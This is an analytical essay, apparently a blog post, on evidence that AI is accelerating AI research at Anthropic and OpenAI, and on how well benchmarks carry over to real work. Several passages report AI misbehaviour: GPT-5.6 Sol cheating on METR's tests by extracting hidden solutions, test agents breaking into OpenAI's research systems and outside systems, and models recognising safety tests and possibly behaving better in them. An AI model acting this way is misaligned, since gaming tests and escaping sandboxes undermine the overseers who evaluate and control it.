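METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included unreleased models' scores, records of training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and notes on which employees were responsible for which advances. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

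METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its central finding on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

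The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR thinks the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. So there is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that it doubled its pace.

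METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. The pace and AI's share together give the research speed-up, the factor by which AI makes research go faster than it would without it:

research speed-up = new pace / (new pace − the part of the increase due to AI)

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up is 2 / (2 − 0.8), or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues got the same figure. If the pace rose only to 1.3 times the old pace and AI caused half of the increase, the speed-up is 1.13. If it tripled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up is 2.1. The formula assumes AI contributed nothing to the old pace, so all three figures may be slightly low.

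METR had some reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that Anthropic had not sped up the growth of its training compute. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, although METR found the staff's figures hard to interpret. But METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI was nonetheless the main cause overall, its share must have grown while the effect of those other causes shrank, which is harder to establish than a single cause at work throughout.

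AI was mostly assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this finding.

### Why readers can't check the inference

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

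Readers can therefore see the estimated rise in AECI, but they cannot check whether AI caused it. To do that, they would need to compare the growth of computing power, staff and spending with the growth in efficiency, and to know which advances came from AI. To judge whether the acceleration will last, they would need the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic also removed. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

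METR's view was incomplete too. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected much of the data and commented on the analysis. They were probably the best-informed people for the job, and METR was completely free to disagree with them, but it could not have noticed if they had left out records it didn't know existed.

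Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety commitments, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide a total such as the yearly growth in research spending, from which a rival could learn how much Anthropic spends but not what it discovered.

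### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates for months. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

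Anthropic released its next risk report in August. Benzinga (2026) quotes the company's view that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

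"Not yet by a factor of 2" and "just below two" are consistent, but they give readers very different impressions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

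The system cards, documents that companies publish with new models, give lower figures for the rise in AECI. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at at least 1.5 times in September, and the card for a smaller Haiku model put it at 1.7. The internal models that raised METR's figure to 1.9 finished training between July and October. These estimates are easy to confuse with those in the risk reports, so the table shows what each one compares.

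| Estimate | What it compares | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Research with and without AI | Under 2 |
| Its private version | Research with and without AI | Just under 2 |
| System card for Opus 5.5 | Recent and earlier growth in AECI | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Haiku model | Recent and earlier growth in AECI | About 1.7 |
| METR, November | Recent and earlier growth in AECI | 1.9 |
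| Staff using the best internal model | Their own productivity with and without AI | About 12 |

In his November statement, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast progress was moving inside the company and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The report could help a great deal if it included the spending and efficiency figures missing from METR's public version, though a second analysis by the same company wouldn't be independent confirmation.

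### From faster staff to faster research

Staff could be 12 times as productive while research goes only about 1.7 times as fast if staff labour counts for about a fifth of research effort, with experiments and everything else making up the rest. The simpler explanation for the gap is that people are bad at estimating how fast they would have worked without AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the earlier claim of a fourfold gain literally. Anthropic would have to get as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee, working without AI, did four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in code. The paper considers this very unlikely. People may instead be thinking of the tasks where they use AI most, or of things they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR (2026), reporting a survey of technical workers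 in May, found that they claimed gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but warned that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

Trials can underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, 30% to 50% of them said they were leaving some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR expects this problem to get worse as the tools improve.

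Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that even so the figure implies a lot. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and finds that under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. A common model of this kind shows how:

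gain in research output = (gain in code)^s

Here s is the weight of coding in research. With eight times the code, research output doubles if s is one third and grows by a factor of 2.8 if s is one half. But if the amount of useful code only triples, output grows by a factor of just 1.4 when s is one third. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. The weak point is his assumption about the quality of the code, which is also the subject of Anthropic's caveat.

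Code is also the part of research where AI is strongest. Anthropic has tested its models on research decisions too, by comparing their choices with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is better evidence that AI is speeding up its own development than the amount of code it writes, although Anthropic designed the comparison and chose the decisions.

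### OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI began publishing similar measurements in September with *Research acceleration* (2026), which it presented as a way for the public to follow how AI drives research inside the company. Fortune (2026) took one figure to mean that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its researchers worked.

The figure measures how long the agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, and divides it into eight-hour days. The result was 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 hours of running time, for each day of human work. A researcher who left three agents running for eight hours would score 3 even if the agents produced nothing useful.

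OpenAI's success rates are more informative. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they generally rose between January and July. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

A second study, which OpenAI published on 18 November, looked at what the agents could do alone. According to ixbt.com, their unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% to 46%. People still supplied most of the core ideas. OpenAI's index was rising by 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than Epoch's index for the industry, which was rising by 14.

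So at OpenAI the agents improved a great deal while the overall pace barely changed. This supports Narayanan's distinction between automating tasks and automating the process that connects them. It also weakens any generalisation from Anthropic, since both companies have very capable models and use them heavily. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

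Safety measures may have slowed OpenAI, but probably not enough to hide a doubling. Help Net Security reports that in July the company shut down a service it used for training after agents broke into its research systems, and then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Restrictions followed, but the pause itself took up only about 3% of the period since August 2025.

### The rival explanations

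Catching up is the rival explanation that best fits the public record. A company that is behind can copy ideas others have already tested, and can improve much faster than the frontier until it draws level. If it starts 10 points behind a frontier that gains 15 points a year and draws level within a year, it gains 25 points. That is almost 1.7 times the frontier's pace, without any help from AI or any change in how fast the frontier advances.

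Mythos fits this explanation because it was far above Anthropic's earlier trend but close to the industry's. The unreleased models fit it less well because they kept rising further above Anthropic's earlier trend, when their pace should have fallen back to the industry's. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, is consistent with both causes having contributed.

Garicano and Imas prefer more spending as the explanation because they find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. METR's finding about training compute seems to be evidence against this, but it provides much less evidence about spending on experiments, data and staff. At OpenAI, experiments used nine times as much computing power as the final training runs.

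In the growth model, a company can double its pace at once by doubling its research effort. To stay at that pace as ideas get harder to find, it must then increase its effort about ninefold each year instead of threefold. Todd finds that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold. Across the frontier companies he counts, revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. If Anthropic put most of its new revenue into research, that spending might have paid for much of its acceleration, at least for a year. One reason to doubt this account is that METR saw the headcount and the spending on AI agents and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The figures that would settle the question aren't public.

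Spending and the feedback loop also partly overlap as explanations. Anthropic's revenue grows because its models improve, so money spent on chips is part of the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The distinction still matters for the forecasts, because a loop that depends on customers and data centres can't produce ten years of progress in six months.

METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the old pace was a quarter below the company's normal one, the acceleration shrinks from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. The industry as a whole had no such slow stretch. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning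 models. Most of METR's baseline falls in that faster period, so a slow stretch would have to be specific to Anthropic or to the way AECI scores the company's older models.

These explanations are compatible, and together they could account for a good part of the increase. It would still be strange if tools that staff use all day, and that make better research decisions than the staff in some tests, had no effect on the pace. METR's figures allow for a speed-up by a factor of about 1.1 to about 2, which is a fair summary of what outsiders can know. The alarming forecasts for 2027 depend on the speed-up being in the upper half of that range and continuing to rise.

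### Data that would separate them

Most of the missing figures already exist inside the companies.

| Explanation | Figures that would test it | What they should show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is speeding up research | Efficiency gains per unit of human labour and computing power | A rise that follows each better internal model |
| Catching up | Anthropic's pace after it drew level with its rivals | A fall to the industry's pace |
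| More spending | Research spending by category, adjusted for prices | Faster growth before the scores speed up |
| A slow baseline | Scores of all models since 2022, dated by when training ended | A recent pace no faster than before the slow stretch |
| A growth spurt | Efficiency gains for each part of the training process | Large gains in a few parts, which then shrink |

Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They chose measures they think a company could publish without revealing much. They found no public data on spending on AI agents for research, which makes it the largest gap.

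An experiment would be more convincing than any of these records. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers or AI agents and others more computing power, and see which teams made more progress. This would show directly whether a shortage of chips stops the loop, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. Their answers would have the usual faults of surveys, but managers who compete for chips every quarter may be better at judging what chips are worth than engineers are at judging how fast they would work without Claude.

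## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark, but they were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts. Today's models can do far more, but rising test scores may still exaggerate how much more useful they have become. This matters for the early forecasts because METR measured Anthropic's doubled pace on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

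### What the tests leave out

METR's original time-horizon paper listed systematic differences between its tasks and real work, several of which Nathan Witkin quotes in his critique for Transformer. A computer scores every task, and no task requires the model to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource carefully, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that tasks in a real workplace often depend on other tasks, that goals can change halfway through, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

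*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) tested how well agents handle incomplete instructions. The study created 285 tasks by taking long tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleting details of the goal, constraints, inputs or context. The agents could ask a simulated user for the missing details, but in a real office every question interrupts someone. Frontier models differed widely in how well they recovered, and most of all in the quality of their questions, how often they asked needlessly, and how often they misread the answers. Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal these differences because their instructions are complete.

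Automatic grading can also pass work that people would reject. SWE-bench Verified is a coding test built from real software projects. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of those projects would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent agents made to pass the test. The agents might have done better with feedback, as a human programmer would, so this result doesn't show the limit of their ability. Some models also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimated the model's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and considers neither figure reliable.

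A moderate difference in quality can produce a large difference in time horizon. Suppose a model passes the automatic test 80% of the time on tasks of some length, but people would accept only half of the answers that pass. Its success rate by their standard is 40%, and its odds of success are a sixth of what they were on the test. If the stricter standard cuts the odds by the same factor at every length, and success declines with task length as slowly as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, the model's horizon shrinks about twentyfold.

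### Naam's comparison

Naam compares time horizons on real work with those one would predict from benchmarks. For real work, he uses the success rates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published for internal tasks of different lengths. OpenAI's figures are monthly through 2026, while Google's, released with its Gemini Argon model, cover a single period. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

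Two of OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. OpenAI says that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If typical lengths for the two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a k of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

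For the benchmark side, Naam relies on a rule of thumb. Among the models METR has tested, five more points on the Epoch index go with a doubling of the 80% horizon:

projected horizon = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀) / 5)

Here E is the new model's index score, and h₀ and E₀ are the horizon and score of a model that METR has tested. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of 4 hours on Naam's chart and an estimated score of 161. With these values for h₀ and E₀, GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 implies a horizon of about 9 hours, close to the projection needed for Naam's comparison. METR's estimate for Mythos was nearer to 3 hours, which would lower the projection to about 7 hours and the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to 27 times.

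| | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon on real work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Horizon implied by benchmarks | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Gap | 33 times | 41 times |
| Time to close it at one doubling every four months | 20 months | 21 months |

Naam adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times.

Naam's adjustment allows for failures that aren't the agent's fault, since researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agent's tools sometimes break. He says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but it can change the 80% horizon considerably. In the rough calculation above, the horizon rises from 16 minutes to 26 if 10% of the tasks were impossible, and to 44 if 20% were. The gap at OpenAI would then be 20 times or 12 times, respectively. But ambiguous tasks are part of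 real work, and a good colleague would notice the ambiguity and ask. Removing all of them would make the figures more like benchmark results again.

### Explaining the gap

Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of testers, since specialists may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own experts work, correcting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of only 3.3 and 4.1 times, which models could close in about eight months at the recent pace. The testers' pay also complicates the comparison. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, it rewarded guessing quickly and giving up early, because testers could then move on to tasks likely to earn them more.

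This correction matters for judging the AI Futures Project. As Naam acknowledges, the *AI 2027* forecasters used METR's scale and said that real tasks might differ considerably from it. A forecast that AI will automate research once it reaches a certain horizon on METR's scale can't be checked directly against minutes on OpenAI's scale. The forecasters would still be wrong if they underestimated the difference, but a 33-fold gap alone doesn't show that they did.

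The choice of tasks also affects success rates, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Suppose they assign 100 tasks of the same length, 70 routine and 30 hard, and the agents complete 60% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 45%. A better model completes 75% of the routine tasks and 25% of the hard ones, so the researchers start giving it 30 routine tasks and 70 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 40%, although the model is better at both kinds.

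Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because success also varies with the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. They did worst, at 25%, when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A shift in what researchers delegate can therefore move the average without any change in the agents. The average can also overstate what agents can do if researchers keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail.

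Whether the gap is growing matters more, because a constant gap would only delay the alarming forecasts. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. The rough calculation gives a similar result for March to October, but only for the 80% horizon.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
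| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's rule implies that horizons double about every four months when the Epoch index rises 14 points a year. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew almost that fast, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. If the pattern is real, agents are getting much better at long tasks but are still unreliable on short ones.

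The widening of the gap may not be real, because the 80% estimate is extrapolated far beyond the two completion rates behind it. If the agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its doubling time would be under eight months. The 50% horizon would barely change. Naam also had rates for other task lengths, which should make his estimate steadier than this one. Still, the claim that the gap is widening needs better support than the claim that it exists.

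The AI Futures Project published its November forecasts before Naam's post, so they are not a response to it. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues say that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, and Naam agrees. Naam is less certain than his chart titles suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could well be the next to do so.

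### Timing people at work

Field trials directly measure whether AI helps people do their jobs. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers didn't notice the slowdown and overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average.

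METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results look better for AI but are hard to interpret (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

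Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably helps more than these figures suggest, because many developers no longer accepted random assignment that might make them work without it, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and people who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

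The trial could have missed a large time saving because developers kept some tasks out of it. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If such jobs made up 30% of everyone's work, and AI saved 90% of the time on them and 4% on the rest, the total saving would be about 30%, but the trial would still have shown 4%.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times and the gain in speed at a median of three times. Both estimates can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the project hardly needed one. The researcher would feel much faster while adding little value.

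METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, each person does about 1.7 times as much with agents as without them. The question was hypothetical, but it had researchers weigh AI against something they know well. The implied gain is far below the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff reported.

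Gains look smaller still when measured by finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a similar comparison for AI research. Volunteers in this contest try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to find the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 should buy roughly 4%. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Only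 the best model was better value than people, and only for budgets up to $3,300. The newest models might do much better, but the ones METR tested were far from replacing the volunteers, even though a computer can score this work automatically.

The best test of whether AI's knowledge of biology helps a beginner in a real laboratory also found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that it was 1.4 times as successful as the internet group on a typical task, but the uncertainty ranged from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling. The result counts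 against the idea that a model's knowledge on a test translates directly into a novice's skill in the laboratory. It doesn't rule out a useful amount of help, and the study didn't test the models of late 2026.

### When one success is enough

On several occasions in 2026, including the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that companies were testing reached real computer systems outside their tests. The Indian Express links these incidents to Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. The incidents show that some dangerous abilities carry over from tests to the real world, even while agents remain too unreliable for many ordinary jobs.

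The two findings are compatible because useful work and harm often need different levels of reliability. Let V be what a success is worth to the person using the AI, F what a failure costs, c the cost of each attempt, and p the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile when

p > (F + c) / (V + F)

A company that gains $100 from a correct answer, loses $1,000 from a wrong one and spends $10 on each attempt needs a success rate of about 92% to break even. A criminal who gains $10,000 from a success, loses nothing from a failure and also spends $10 on each attempt needs only 0.1%.

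The company requires a much higher success rate than any in METR's charts. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. Extending its curve to the levels Marcus wants shortens that to about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. Such a long extrapolation can't be exact, but it explains how the same model can astonish people in a demonstration and still be exhausting to supervise.

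Someone who wants to do harm can't always keep trying after a failure, though. An attacker whose first attempts set off an alarm may not get many more. Laboratory work takes time and materials, and a beginner may not know which step went wrong, so the low success rates in the biology trial are more reassuring than the same rates would be for a computer attack. If an AI system tried to escape human control and failed, developers who were watching might also notice and react in time to prevent another attempt.

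Some useful work can also tolerate frequent failure. When a computer can check each mathematical proof, one success among thousands of attempts is enough. AI research is partly like this, since the NanoGPT contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 73% of the time, and a cheap, trustworthy experiment could identify the success. Naam's 80% horizon is too strict a measure for this kind of search.

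It is a better measure for work that is hard to check. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work by OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so every extra attempt adds to their work. Repeated attempts also don't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as an ambiguous instruction. The share of AI research that is easy to check therefore matters more for the early forecasts than any single horizon, and neither Naam's figures nor METR's measure it.

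Tests of whether a model behaves safely may carry over to real work even less well than tests of what it can do. In another of METR's notes, from November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than it would in the same situation during real work.

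## How earlier forecasts have fared

Past forecasts seem to show a similar gap between tests and real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that models get more impressive as fast as people with short timelines (early dates for human-level AI) predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If so, cautious experts should have underestimated progress on benchmarks, and the writers of alarming scenarios should have overestimated how quickly AI would affect the world. The forecasts that have resolved support the first prediction better than the second.

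### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

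| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, giving each one 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on better language models. If they count as a single outcome, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratios could be multiplied together, and would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

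Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect experts' optimism about their own fields.

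Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. According to the institute, these rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

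This fits *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. The paper argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in many technologies is regular enough to extrapolate, and that combining many people's predictions improves them.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect fast progress have forecast benchmark results more accurately. In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives the survey's median forecasts.

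| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
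| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their error on revenue was much larger, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure from August 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, when it actually grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that, even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, their assumption would have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion.

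The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters had badly underestimated how much models help non-experts with biology. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the question depended on OpenAI's own rating, and a company can sensibly raise a rating as a precaution. The forecasters could have misjudged the rating and still been partly right about biology. The randomized trial with novices, which used models from mid-2025, found little benefit in the laboratory.

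Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. That makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean, because a year of scores can't resolve that disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmark gains reveal less about how close AGI is than Lifland does.

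### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

That average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion when the scenario predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted a company valuation of $500 billion in June, which came in October.

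The overall figure also depends on how the grader combines the results. The project averaged by category. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 0.75, with a median of 0.84, largely because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The project reports two grades for METR's 80% time horizon. The pace was 1.04 when measured against a central run of the 2025 forecasting model, and 0.66 against the curve the project published in 2025, which contained an error. A strict judge would use the second grade, since the published curve is the forecast people saw.

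The factor by which AI speeds up AI software research got the worst grade, 17%. In comments on a Second Thoughts post, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that this came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. For example, forecasters might believe the factor is 1.3 and predict that it will be 1.5 in a year, then learn that it was really 1.1 at the start and has risen to 1.3. The factor has grown by 0.2, as they predicted, but it hasn't grown at all relative to their original estimate of the starting point. The forecasters were still wrong about the level, and a lower level means that AI has further to go before it automates research.

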